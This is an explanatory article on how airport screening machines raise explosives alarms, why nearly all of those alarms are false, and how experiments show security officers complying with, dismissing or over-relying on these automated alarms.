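# Automated Alarms in Airport Security Screening and the Officers Who Review Them

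## What happens at an airport checkpoint when a machine raises an alarm?

Airport security screening is the inspection of travellers and their bags before boarding to keep weapons, explosives and other prohibited items off aircraft. Machines do much of this inspection, and when one detects something that may be a threat, it raises an alarm. An officer then has to find out what caused it. In the United States most of these officers work for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), a federal agency, while in other countries they may work for the airport, the police or a contractor. *Oversight of the Department of Homeland Security* (McNeill, 2026), testimony to Congress by the official then running TSA, reports that the agency screened almost 907 million travellers in 2025, along with 2.1 billion carry-on bags and 480 million checked bags. Very few of these travellers and bags carried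 anything dangerous, so nearly all the alarms they set off were false.

### From the document desk to the search table

The first machine a traveller uses at a US checkpoint is often at the document desk, where TSA has what it calls Credential Authentication Technology. According to GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026), a yearly review by the audit office of the US Congress, the machine authenticates the identity document, confirms the traveller's flight reservation and prescreened security status, and compares the traveller's face with the picture on the document. The face comparison is optional, as McNeill (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Oversight Hearing*. An alarm at this desk is a failed check, such as a document the machine cannot authenticate or a face that does not match. The officer then examines the document and the person, and may ask for further proof of identity.

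The traveller and bag now separate, and the bag moves along a belt into an X-ray machine. Older machines produce a flat image, while newer ones use computed tomography (CT), as hospital scanners do. TSA (2020) described a camera that spins around the conveyor belt to produce a three-dimensional view. An officer studies the image on a screen, along with any marks added by the machine's software. GAO reported that TSA has had authority since August 2025 to introduce remote and cross-lane screening, which lets an officer read images from a lane elsewhere. If the officer at the screen does not clear the bag, a colleague at a search table opens it.

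Meanwhile the traveller walks through a metal detector or stands in a body scanner. A metal detector gives no picture of the object that set it off. A body scanner uses millimetre waves, a kind of radio wave that passes through clothing, and its software marks where on the body it has found something unexpected. An officer beyond the machine deals with the alarm, usually by patting down that area.

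Another machine, the explosives trace detector, tests for explosive residue. An officer wipes a small cloth, or swab, over a bag, an object or the traveller's hands and feeds it into the detector. Officers use swabs mostly in secondary screening, the further check that follows an alarm, but they also swab some travellers who have not set off an alarm. A positive swab is itself an alarm and requires another check.

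People and machines divide the work differently at each of these stations. *Assessment of Technologies Deployed to Improve Aviation Security* (National Research Council, 1999) divides every inspection into functions, including searching, deciding and responding. In automated bag screening, the machine searches and the officer decides. The report considers this split reasonable because people are unreliable at visual search. With a trace detector, the officer searches by choosing where to wipe and wiping properly. The machine then analyses the sample and shows an alarm or no alarm, so the result depends on how well the officer collected the sample.

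### How software recognises a possible explosive

An explosives detection system is software, together with its scanner, that flags material resembling explosives. Versions for cabin baggage go by the abbreviation EDSCB in Europe. The software does not look for the outline of a bomb. It estimates what the things in the bag consist of. (Programs that recognise guns and knives by their appearance are a separate and more recent development.)

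The estimate starts from how much of an X-ray beam gets through an object. For a beam of a single energy *E* passing through one uniform material, the transmitted fraction is

*T* = exp(−*μ* · *ρ* · *x*)

where *ρ* is the material's density, *x* is its thickness, and *μ* measures how strongly each unit of mass weakens the beam. The value of *μ* depends on the energy of the X-rays and on the atomic number of the material, that is, the number of protons in each of its atoms. A single measurement cannot separate these influences: a thick piece of something light may dim the beam exactly as much as a thin piece of something heavy.

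A second measurement at a different X-ray energy helps, because *μ* changes with energy differently for each element. The two measurements give two equations, which software can solve for the atomic number and the product *ρx*, called area density. *Atomic number estimation of dual energy cargo radiographs* (Lalor and Danagoulian, 2023) applies this principle to cargo containers, and the physics is the same for a suitcase. Most objects are mixtures or compounds, so the software works with an *effective* atomic number, which is the atomic number of an imaginary pure element that would weaken the beam in the same way.

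CT can separate an object's density from its thickness, which a measurement of area density cannot do. The machine measures the bag from many angles, reconstructs its contents as a block of tiny cubes, and estimates a value for each cube. The software groups neighbouring cubes with similar values into objects, then compares each object's estimated density and effective atomic number with stored ranges typical of explosives. If an object's values fall inside a range, the machine raises an alarm and frames the object on the officer's screen.

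*Direct reconstruction of the effective atomic number of materials* treats both quantities, along with information about chemical composition, as necessary for fully reliable detection of explosives. But the two quantities do not uniquely identify a material. *Multi-Energy Radiography Against Terrorism* compared an explosive with a common household product and found that their effective atomic numbers differed by no more than 10 to 15 per cent, while that of aluminium was nearly twice as high. So the software can easily tell organic material from metal, but some harmless organic items have values very close to those of explosives. If engineers widen the stored ranges, the machine catches more explosives but also flags more groceries and toiletries. An alarm means that something in the bag has the physical properties of an explosive, within the accuracy of the measurement, but it does not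 identify the item.

### Looking, opening and touching

The quickest way to check an alarm is to look more closely at the image. In on-screen alarm resolution, the officer turns the image, examines the framed object and its surroundings, and decides from the image alone whether something ordinary explains the alarm and it can be cleared. With the CT machines of the 1990s, the National Research Council panel noted, officers could also call for additional scans, and they still had to search the rest of the image even when they felt sure the framed object was harmless. *Bulk Explosives Detection*, a chapter of the same assessment published by National Academies Press, reports that resolving an alarm took 50 seconds on average in an early airport test of one such machine.

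TSA has presented the ability to clear a bag from its image as one of the benefits of CT. In HSToday's *TSA's Checkpoint CT Rollout Continues at Orlando Melbourne and Quad City Airports*, a regional TSA director said that officers could rotate the image and confirm that a bag held no threat without opening it. The traveller may never learn that there was an alarm. But the officer has judged the bag only from an image, and if that judgement is wrong, a dangerous object continues to the gate.

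Opening the bag gives better evidence than the image. The officer at the search table finds the object that the machine marked, looks at it directly and may swab it. Under a rule of automatic referral, every alarmed bag is searched this way, whatever the officer at the screen thinks of the image. The search takes a few minutes of the officer's and the traveller's time, and a stranger handles the traveller's belongings. The officer can also miss the real cause of the alarm by mistaking a harmless item for it and ending the search.

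When a machine raises an alarm on a person, the officer has to check by hand because there is no detailed picture to study, partly to protect privacy. The National Academies Press chapter predicted in 1999 that body imaging would probably not come into use at the threat level of the time, because passengers would object to an operator seeing revealing images of them. Body scanners did come into use, but current software shows the officer a generic outline with a marked area instead of the traveller's own body. The officer cannot tell from the outline whether a weapon or a fold of cloth caused the alarm.

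Trace alarms don't fit neatly into any of these patterns, because there is no image to rotate and there may be no object to find. The National Research Council panel said they are typically resolved through procedures, such as questioning the passenger whose bag caused the alarm.

### Overrides, hits and false alarms

An officer overrides the machine by clearing something it flagged or stopping something it did not flag. Under automatic referral, an officer may not clear an alarmed bag on the basis of its image, but can still stop a bag that the machine passed if the officer sees that bag's image.

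Clearing a bag that set off an alarm is the more uncomfortable decision. Explosives are rare, but they are more likely to be in a bag with an alarm than in one without. The National Research Council panel called the decision perceptually difficult and "emotionally charged", and argued that officers need their managers' backing when they make it.

Two rates describe how well a machine performs, alone or together with an officer. The *hit rate* is the share of real threats flagged, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless bags or people flagged. Suppose a machine screens ten bags in a test, and two hold a prohibited item while eight are harmless. The machine flags one of the two dangerous bags and two of the harmless ones. Its hit rate is one in two, or 50 per cent, and its false alarm rate is two in eight, or 25 per cent. An officer then looks at all ten images and overrides the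 machine twice, clearing one bag it flagged and flagging one it did not.

| | Dangerous bags stopped (of 2) | Hit rate | Harmless bags stopped (of 8) | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 1 | 50% | 2 | 25% |
| Officer makes two correct overrides | 2 | 100% | 1 | 12.5% |
| Officer makes two wrong overrides | 0 | 0% | 3 | 37.5% |

In the middle row, the officer clears a harmless bag that the machine flagged and stops a dangerous bag that it missed. In the bottom row, the officer clears a dangerous bag that the machine flagged and stops a harmless bag that it passed. Both results are possible because officers can override the machine, so the value of letting them do so depends on how often they are right.

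The false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that trigger an alarm, not the share of alarms that are false. In the example, the machine's false alarm rate is 25 per cent, yet two of its three alarms are false. Even a low rate can produce many false alarms. If machines with automatic detection had screened all 2.1 billion bags that TSA officers handled at checkpoints in 2025, each percentage point of the false alarm rate would have meant about 21 million harmless bags flagged.

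Regulators write both measures into their standards. To certify an explosives detection system for checked bags in the 1990s, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then regulated US aviation security, required a minimum hit rate, a maximum false alarm rate and a speed of at least 450 bags an hour. It kept the two rates secret. The National Academies Press chapter pointed out that the FAA's tests counted a hit whenever the machine raised an alarm on a bag containing an explosive, even if a harmless object in the bag had triggered the alarm. This weakness may do little harm where an officer empties every alarmed bag, but an officer who clears alarms from the image needs the frame to be around the explosive.

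The chapter also reported that a certified system at San Francisco airport detected simulated bombs at 102 per cent of the required rate when only its automatic alarms were counted. Once operators resolved the alarms, the overall detection rate fell measurably, because some operators cleared bags that the machine had flagged correctly. Blind tests in San Francisco and Atlanta showed the same tendency.

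### From the hold to the cabin

The United States began screening airline passengers in 1972 in response to a rise in hijackings, and at first focused on metal weapons. On 21 December 1988, a bomb in the hold destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. Airport X-ray machines at the time could not reliably reveal plastic explosives. Congress passed the Aviation Security Improvement Act in 1990 and set a goal of having new detection equipment in place by November 1993.

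The FAA missed that date, partly because of false alarms. *Technical Problems Slow Development and Approval of U.S. Airport Explosive Detection Systems* (Lawton, 1994) summarised a GAO investigation of the delay. The FAA had intended to make airlines install a machine that probed bags with neutrons, at an estimated cost of $897 million. A presidential commission objected in 1990 because the machine's false alarm rate was unacceptably high when it searched for amounts of explosive as small as investigators believed had destroyed the Pan Am aircraft. By the end of 1993 the FAA had tested seven newer prototypes in the laboratory, and none fully met its standards. Under those standards, published that year, an automated system would sound the alarm and a human operator would then screen the bag, as happens today.

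CT was the first technology to pass. Airports received their first machines under a new federal programme in January 1997 and had more than 70 by January 1999, all for checked bags. Carry-on bags still went through conventional X-ray machines. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created TSA and ordered explosives screening for all checked baggage. McNeill told the House in 2026 that Congress had reserved $250 million a year from a passenger fee for checked-baggage technology, starting in 2004.

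CT screening of cabin bags came much later. TSA began trying CT at two checkpoints in 2017 (TSA, 2019) and bought its first 300 checkpoint systems in 2019. It had installed about 634 by April 2023 (TSA, 2023) and 968 by April 2025. GAO counted 1,011 at the end of September 2025, roughly 45 per cent of the 2,263 that TSA needs. Airports and others had donated about 151 of the units TSA had acquired by then.

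Elsewhere the change is just as uneven, and travellers notice it mainly through the rules on liquids. According to TSA's *Computed Tomography*, CT can automatically detect explosives, "including liquids". This weakens the case for limiting bottles to 100 millilitres. The British government had to extend its deadline for installing the scanners, Swanson (2024) reported in *UK Airports Receive Extension for CT Security Scanner Installation*. By August 2026 some European airports allowed containers of up to two litres while many others kept the old limit, according to Su (2026) in *Valiz hazırlarken dikkat! Uçak yolculuğunda 100 ml kuralı değişiyor*.

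Forecasts differ on when the United States will finish installing CT scanners and identity machines. McNeill's 2025 testimony gave 2043 for CT and 2049 for the identity machines, and GAO reported that budget cuts could delay CT by a year, to fiscal 2044. In May 2026 the head of the main US airline association, Sununu (2026), in *TSA Modernization*, told the House that at current funding CT would not reach every airport until fiscal 2049, and put the identity machines at fiscal 2042. But GAO also expects the identity machines to be finished in September 2049, so the airline testimony may have swapped the two dates. Sununu blamed funding and government shutdowns for the slow pace, and added that, according to TSA, adequate funding could allow both programmes to finish by fiscal 2029.

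## Why are nearly all alarms false, and what does that do to an officer?

Nearly all alarms are false because nearly all bags are harmless. The share of alarms that are false depends on the hit rate, the false alarm rate and how often a bag contains a threat.

### The arithmetic of rare threats

The *positive predictive value* (PPV) of a machine is the share of its alarms that are true. If *H* is the hit rate, *F* the false alarm rate and *p* the share of bags that contain a threat, then true alarms make up *Hp* of all bags and false alarms make up *F*(1 − *p*). So

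PPV = *Hp* / (*Hp* + *F*(1 − *p*))

Suppose a machine has a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, and one bag in a million contains a bomb. Out of a billion bags, 1,000 contain bombs, and the machine flags 800 of them. It also flags 5 per cent of the harmless bags, or almost 50 million, so about one alarm in 62,500 is true.

Real bombs must be much rarer than that. US checkpoints handle about 2.1 billion carry-on bags a year, so one in a million would mean some 2,100 bombs every year. (Forgotten pocket knives are another matter, and a machine that looks for knives will be right more often.)

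If experimenters use the same machine but put a threat in 3 per cent of bags, 30 out of every 1,000 bags contain a threat. The machine flags 24 of those, along with 48 or 49 of the harmless bags, so about one alarm in three is true. This share is higher than in the airport example only because more of the bags contain threats. Experimenters have little choice but to include so many, because at one threat per million a participant would need to look at about a million images to see a single bomb. But alarms in such an experiment are right roughly 20,000 times as often as in the airport example, so officers may well treat them differently than they would at an airport.

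The airport alarm is still informative, because a bag that sets it off is 16 times as likely to contain a bomb as a bag picked at random (80 divided by 5). But bombs are so rare that the alarm is nearly always false, even though it is the officer's best clue.

### Moving the threshold

An explosives detection system has to turn its measurements into a yes or a no. One can think of it as scoring how closely each object resembles an explosive and raising an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold, like widening the stored ranges, catches more threats but also flags more harmless bags. Raising it does the reverse.

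Signal detection theory, which psychologists apply to people as well as machines, separates the choice of threshold from the quality of the measurement. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the typical scores of threats and of harmless items. The *criterion*, *c*, is the position of the threshold. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)  and  *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

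where *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. The illustrative machine has a *d′* of about 2.5. The table shows what would happen if engineers moved its threshold and changed nothing else, again with one bomb per million bags.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 56% | 1% | 1 in 18,000 |
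| Middle | 80% | 5% | 1 in 62,500 |
| Low | 95% | 20% | 1 in 210,000 |

No setting makes true alarms common. The high threshold does best on that measure, but it lets through nearly half the bombs.

Few figures for real machines have been published. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) gives ranges for the multi-view X-ray systems that European rules accept for screening cabin bags with laptops left inside. These machines take flat images from several angles, and have hit rates of 75 to 90 per cent and false alarm rates of 6 to 20 per cent. If one bag in a million held a bomb, about one alarm in 67,000 would be true at the best of these rates, and about one in 267,000 at the worst. Comparable figures for the newer CT cabin-bag scanners do not appear to be public, so nobody outside the industry and its regulators can tell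 how much CT has improved on these rates.

A system's overall accuracy can hide how many of its alarms are false. The system that Huegli and colleagues simulated for their experiment had a hit rate of 75 per cent and a false alarm rate of 9 per cent. With explosives in 4.2 per cent of the images, it was right 90 per cent of the time, and just over a quarter of its alarms were true. At one bomb per million bags, its accuracy would rise slightly, to about 91 per cent, but only one alarm in 120,000 would be true. A system that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9999 per cent of the time at that rate, while missing every bomb.

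Engineers can also improve detection and reduce false alarms by running a scanner more slowly. The National Academies' *Baseline Characteristics of Explosives-Detection Systems Based on X-ray-Computed Tomography* gives certification results for one 1990s hold-baggage scanner in two operating modes. In the slower mode, it detected explosives at 106 per cent of the required rate and produced 60 per cent of the permitted false alarms. The faster mode handled over a third more bags an hour, but detection fell to 100 per cent of the requirement and false alarms rose to 95 per cent of the limit.

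### False alarms in the baggage hall

Machines did worse at airports than in the laboratory where they were certified. One CT model's false alarm rate was 90 per cent of the permitted limit when the FAA certified it, but exceeded the limit on real passengers' bags in San Francisco. The size of the excess is unclear because the National Academies chapter gives 150 per cent of the permitted rate in a table but up to 150 per cent *above* it in the text, which would be up to two and a half times the limit.

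The San Francisco operators lowered the detection rate, but they also dismissed most of these false alarms. According to the same table, false alarms fell from 150 to 5 per cent of the permitted rate, while detection fell from 102 to 89 per cent of the required rate. The operators therefore removed about 97 per cent of the false alarms and about one in eight of the true ones. Their judgement worked like a second, higher threshold after the machine's. The detection figures come from only 131 test samples, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

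About ten years later, the Department of Homeland Security asked the National Research Council to find out why hold-baggage CT raised so many false alarms. The council's committee met four times in 2008 and 2009 and watched screening at San Francisco airport. It noted that TSA had put a high priority on detection and had to accept many false alarms as a result. TSA estimated that each percentage point of the false alarm rate cost the government millions of dollars a year, mostly in staff time. Airports also needed secure rooms for opening bags and a way to return each bag to the right flight.

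The committee divided the troublesome bags into two groups. In the first, the machine could not classify the bag because X-rays could not penetrate a solid object, the bag lay partly outside the scanned area, or the conveyor system had lost track of it. These bags went straight to the inspection room before an officer could clear them from an image, and better detection software would not help with them. In the second group, the machine had flagged something harmless as a possible explosive, either because an item's measured properties fell within the range set for threats or because the software had merged several neighbouring items into one object that met the criteria. Engineers could reduce these errors with finer measurements and software that separates objects more reliably.

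The committee could not tell how much each cause contributed. TSA's systems recorded much of the relevant data, but nobody collected or analysed it comprehensively. Even the share of bags on which the machine reached no decision was not readily available. Nobody could distinguish alarms caused by faulty hardware or a badly reconstructed image from those caused by the recognition software. The committee therefore considered better use of existing data as one remedy. It also considered contracts that might give manufacturers a reason to reduce false alarms, and lessons from medical CT.

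It also considered scanning a bag more than once and adding technologies that measure something else, such as X-ray diffraction or mass spectrometry. Suppose a second test is as accurate as the illustrative machine above, its errors are independent of the machine's, and an alarm counts only if both tests trigger it. The false alarm rate falls from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent, and about one alarm in 3,900 is true instead of one in 62,500. But the hit rate falls from 80 to 64 per cent, because a bomb now has to trigger both tests. Engineers could lower both thresholds to recover some of the lost hits, but some of the false alarms would return.

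### Crying wolf

Besides their cost, false alarms worried the committee because officers who come to expect a harmless cause may become less likely to recognise a real threat. Psychologists call the tendency to disregard alarms after many false ones the *cry-wolf effect*, a term that Huegli and colleagues trace to work by Breznitz in 1983. They describe it as a loss of *compliance*, or how often a person treats an alarmed item as a threat. Researchers have observed the effect in several fields, and in extreme cases people ignored the alarms entirely.

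An officer who suspects that an alarm is false is probably right, but would be wrong to conclude that the bag isn't worth checking. In the illustrative airport, if each bag search takes three minutes, officers would spend about 3,100 hours searching alarmed bags for every bomb they found. That is less than two years of one person's working time, which is worth spending to prevent a bombing. But hardly any officer would ever find a bomb. The rest would find only harmless items such as toiletries and groceries, search after search.

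Officers can also trust the machine too much when it doesn't raise an alarm. *Reliance* is how often a person treats an item without an alarm as harmless, and it tends to increase when the machine rarely misses a threat. An officer who has stopped looking closely will also miss any threat the machine misses. Huegli and colleagues link the cry-wolf effect to frequent false alarms, and excessive reliance to high hit rates. A lower alarm threshold raises both rates, so it could make officers more likely both to dismiss alarms and to trust the machine when there is no alarm.

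Both effects should be stronger when images are hard to read, because an officer who cannot make out the object can judge an alarm only by the machine's record, which consists almost entirely of false alarms. An officer who can recognise a bomb can check the machine and notice when it is right. In experiments, officers comply with alarms less when a smaller share of them is true.

The committee's evidence for its worry was indirect. It cited two experiments in which people searched for rare targets without automated alarms, and one of the papers expressed doubt that rarity was a general cause of misses. The effect tested in these experiments is separate from that of false alarms and would trouble officers even if there were none.

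### Missing what is rarely there

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it seldom appears. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe, with Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, demonstrated this *prevalence effect* with volunteers who searched crowded images somewhat like those from a baggage scanner. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one image in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

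In 2007, Wolfe's group made its experiments more like airport screening by using images of bags containing guns and knives. Volunteers missed about 20 per cent of the threats when 20 dangerous bags were in a stack of 40, and over 40 per cent when the same number were in a stack of 1,000. They also raised false alarms less often when threats were rare. Cain stresses in *Vigilance decrement* that these volunteers were not airport officers.

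Some misses may happen because someone who has pressed "no" a hundred times in a row presses it again an instant before noticing the target. People missed fewer rare targets when experimenters let them take back an answer. But in harder searches, including searches of simulated baggage, the prevalence effect persisted even when people could correct their answers.

In 2013 Wolfe and colleagues reported results from 125 newly trained airport officers in the United States, who took part during their final evaluation. The officers first searched three blocks of simulated bags, without feedback, in which at most 5 per cent of bags held a threat. In the next block half the bags held a threat, and the officers received feedback after each answer. A final block returned to rare threats without feedback. The officers detected a larger share of the threats when threats were common, as the volunteers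 had. They also did better in the final block than in the first three, so the block of frequent threats with feedback seems to have helped for a while. The experiment cannot show whether the frequency or the feedback was responsible.

None of this took place at a working checkpoint. The nearest equivalent is a hospital study in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload over nine months. Specialists missed a much larger share of these cancers than when they read the same mammograms in a set where cancer was common.

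Tiredness does not explain the pattern. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, officers screened simulated cabin bags for an hour, some with breaks and some without. Neither group got worse over the hour, although breaks reduced distress. Changing how often threats appeared did shift the officers' criterion, the point at which they would call something a threat.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found the same shift in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one. This criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large, but sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from harmless items, showed no reliable change. There was no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Another mechanism is that people look at fewer objects in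 each image when targets are rare, according to eye-tracking research in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

The pooled figure may be too high for airports. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which may mean that null results went unpublished. The shift was also larger in experiments that gave feedback after every answer, since repeatedly being told that "no" was correct teaches people how rare the target is. Officers seldom learn whether they were right to clear a bag. On the other hand, most of the experiments put a target in 2 to 5 per cent of images, and very few went below 1 per cent. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift grew as targets became rarer, but nobody can safely extrapolate that trend to one in a million.

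Data from a baggage-search game cover somewhat rarer items. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by its players. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Players have less at stake than officers do. Still, encountering plenty of other illegal items did not keep them alert to the rarest ones.

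An obvious remedy is to show people more targets. Airports already do something like this by inserting stored threat images and running covert tests, which raise the apparent frequency of threats to about 2 to 4 per cent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe's group tried seven changes in 2007, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. Those bursts also raised false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered 50 extra targets among 250 ordinary searches for a letter T among Ls. The 50 students who searched this way found more of the rare targets without raising more false alarms. Another 52 students, who met frequent targets in a single burst, improved about as much. When students had two different letters to find, however, the extra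 targets helped them find each letter only in proportion to how often that letter appeared among the extra targets. If the same holds for X-ray images, frequent practice with guns may do little to help officers find bombs.

Other remedies have failed, including forced delays before answering and live feedback on which parts of an image a person had not yet looked at. The prevalence effect did disappear when experimenters asked people to pick out the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was present. But a checkpoint run this way would flag every bag, as Becker and colleagues point out. Other experimenters therefore added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked really was the target, and the prevalence effect returned. An officer judging an alarm is in much the same position as people at that second step. The machine has already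 marked the most suspicious object, and the officer must decide whether it is a real threat, when the right answer is nearly always no.

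## How well do officers tell true alarms from false ones in X-ray images?

In simulated screening, professional officers tell true alarms from false ones much better than chance. They dismiss most false alarms, but they also dismiss a small share of true alarms when the bomb is easy to recognise and about half when it is hard. Almost all the evidence comes from one circle of researchers in Switzerland, who showed certified officers X-ray images with alarms and asked which bags they would stop.

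### Agreeing with the machine

Researchers calculate compliance and reliance as proportions:

compliance = alarmed images on which the officer reports a threat ÷ all alarmed images

reliance = images without an alarm that the officer clears ÷ all images without an alarm

Researchers need to count compliance with true and false alarms separately, because the overall rate does not show how well officers tell them apart. If 30 alarms in 100 were true, an officer who accepted every true alarm and dismissed every false one would have a compliance rate of only 30 per cent. An officer who accepted 30 of the alarms at random would have the same rate but would stop only about nine of the 30 threats. Reliance, or clearing bags that raise no alarm, needs the same split, because clearing a harmless bag is correct, while clearing a dangerous one is what psychologists call an *omission error*.

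Both rates measure how often officers agree with the machine, not how much the alarms influence them. An officer who ignored the alarms and judged every bag by eye would still agree with the machine much of the time, because both would often be right. Measuring the alarms' influence requires a comparison with officers who have no machine.

### When more of the alarms are true

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 officers on simulated cabin bags. The officers looked for guns, knives, complete bombs and other explosives that are harder to recognise. Red frames marked possible explosives, and the officers decided whether each bag contained a threat. The experiment compared three machine settings, according to *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of CASRA, the Swiss research centre that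 ran the study.

| Machine setting | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Alarms that were true | Alarms officers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86% | 20% | about 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | about 50% | 48% |
| Standard, but active for only a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | about 30% | 32% |

The standard setting and the setting with fewer false alarms both have a *d′* of about 1.9, so they are effectively the same machine at two alarm thresholds. The part-time setting simulates using the machine only on bags selected based on passenger and flight risk.

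Officers accepted alarms at almost exactly the rate at which the alarms were true. Psychologists call this pattern *probability matching*, and it is a poor policy for anyone who cannot tell a true alarm from a false one. If 30 per cent of alarms are true, an officer who stops 30 per cent of the flagged bags at random will let through 70 per cent of the explosives the machine flagged, whereas stopping every flagged bag would let none of them through. Dismissing every alarm would let all of them through, yet it would still give the right answer more often than matching, 70 per cent of the time against 58 per cent.

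These officers accepted true alarms more often than false ones, so their decisions were better than chance. They could recognise complete bombs without help, and officers and machine together detected 79 to 88 per cent of these, even in the setting where the machine flagged only 21 per cent. In the standard setting, officers dismissed about half of the true alarms on explosives that were harder to recognise, and so detected fewer of them than the machine would have alone. An earlier experiment by Hättenschwiler and colleagues, with images taken from a single angle, had a similar result.

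The rise in compliance from 28 to 48 per cent seems to only partly support the researchers' view that officers dismissed alarms because of the cry-wolf effect. Some of the rise comes from the larger share of true alarms. An officer who always accepts 60 per cent of true alarms and 14 per cent of false ones would comply with 28 per cent of alarms when 30 per cent are true, and with 37 per cent when half are true. Only a rise beyond 37 per cent would show a change in the officer's behaviour. Officers may also have dismissed some alarms because they saw nothing wrong with the framed object, which they could have done without any experience of false alarms.

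Officers cleared most of the machine's false alarms. In the standard setting, they cleared so many that they stopped about the same share of harmless bags as in the other two settings, and only slightly more than without a machine.

### When the bomb is harder to recognise

Two years later, Huegli and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty directly. They analysed answers from 98 officers at an international airport. Each officer judged 384 images, 16 of which contained bombs. One group worked without a machine and saw electronics screened separately from the bags. The other officers had the machine described earlier, with a hit rate of 75 per cent and a false alarm rate of 9 per cent. Some saw electronics screened separately, and others saw bags with the electronics left inside, which makes the images harder to read.

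| Officers with the machine | Electronics screened separately | Electronics left in the bag |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms dismissed | 42% | 54% |
| False alarms dismissed | 87% | 92% |
| Bombs missed when the machine raised no alarm | 60% | 82% |
| All bombs detected (calculated) | 54% | 39% |

The paper gives the machine's overall accuracy as 90 per cent in some places and 83 per cent in another. The trial counts support the higher figure. The machine flagged 12 of the 16 bombs and raised no alarm on 334 images without bombs, which makes 346 correct results out of 384, or 90 per cent.

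When electronics were screened separately, officers who had the machine detected more bombs than officers who did not, but they also stopped nearly twice the share of harmless images. They would have detected even more bombs by stopping only the images the machine flagged, which included 75 per cent of the bombs, and would have stopped about the same share of harmless bags, roughly one in ten. This comparison is a little unfair to the officers, because they were also looking for guns and knives, which the machine could not detect, and some of their false alarms must have come from that search. But people often do worse with a decision aid than is statistically possible, according to *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, which compared aided performance with several mathematical models of joint decisions.

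Huegli and colleagues argue that officers dismissed more true alarms on the harder images because they could not recognise the bombs. A rough calculation from the group averages suggests instead that officers told true alarms from false ones equally well in both conditions, but demanded more evidence before stopping a bag when the images were cluttered. Their *d′*, a measure of how well they separated true alarms from false ones, is about 1.3 whether electronics were screened separately or left in the bag. Their criterion, a measure of how much evidence they required, rises from about 0.5 to about 0.75 when electronics were left in the bag. This is a reason to doubt Huegli and colleagues' explanation but does not refute it, because the calculation uses averages and the difference in how the two groups treated false alarms was small enough to be due to chance.

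Officers in this experiment did not simply accept alarms at the rate at which the alarms were true. That rate was about 26 per cent in both conditions, but the overall share officers accepted works out at about 25 per cent for separate electronics and only 18 per cent for electronics in bags.

The alarms were also less informative than the machine's 90 per cent accuracy suggests. The machine flagged 12 of the 16 bombs, but it also flagged 34 of the 48 harmless images that were closest to them in content, and none of the other 288. Among the images that were hard to judge, an alarm appeared on 75 per cent of the dangerous ones and 71 per cent of the harmless ones, so it hardly changed the odds that an image contained a bomb. Officers accepted 58 per cent of the true alarms and only 13 per cent of the false ones, so they must have relied almost entirely on their own reading of the image. The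 alarms may have made them more willing to stop a bag without helping them much to recognise a bomb, which would explain why detection and false stops rose together.

The figures for bombs without an alarm need more caution. Each officer saw only four such bombs, so each percentage is based on roughly 130 answers. Huegli and colleagues attribute the misses to overreliance on the machine. But officers might have missed the same four bombs without any machine, because they were hard to see, and the published results do not include that comparison. The experiment shows that officers are a weak safeguard against the machine's misses when images are difficult, but not how much of that weakness the machine caused.

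### When the alarm is in the wrong place

An explosives detection system can also mark a harmless object when a prohibited item is elsewhere in the same image. This kind of alarm is called a *miscue*. An officer who correctly decides that the marked object is harmless may then stop searching.

Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested how well officers tell true alarms from false ones. They recruited 112 officers from one airport and analysed the results of 99, excluding six for incomplete data and seven for unusually low detection rates. Such exclusions are common in experiments, but the weakest officers at an airport still screen bags.

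Each officer judged 534 images, including 64 with bombs, 32 with guns and 32 with knives. The simulated machine correctly flagged 48 of the bombs and raised 32 wrong alarms. The researchers varied only where the wrong alarms fell. For one group, they were all on harmless bags. For another, they were all miscues, on images with guns or knives. For a mixed group, half were on harmless bags and half were miscues. The officers knew that miscues could happen and had practised on 66 images with feedback.

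Miscues reduced the detection of knives by about 8 percentage points. The effect on guns, which are easier to recognise, was smaller and less consistent. Officers detected 90 to 93 per cent of the bombs in every group, with no reliable difference between groups.

The loss of 8 points is an average over all the knives, including those in images without a miscue. In the group whose wrong alarms were all miscues, half of the knives were in images with a miscue. If officers missed extra knives only in those images, detection there must have fallen by about 16 points. However, the researchers counted a knife as detected only if the officer clicked on the knife itself. Some officers may have stopped the bag because of the miscue and clicked on the framed object. That would have counted as a miss, though at an airport a colleague would have opened the bag and might have found the knife.

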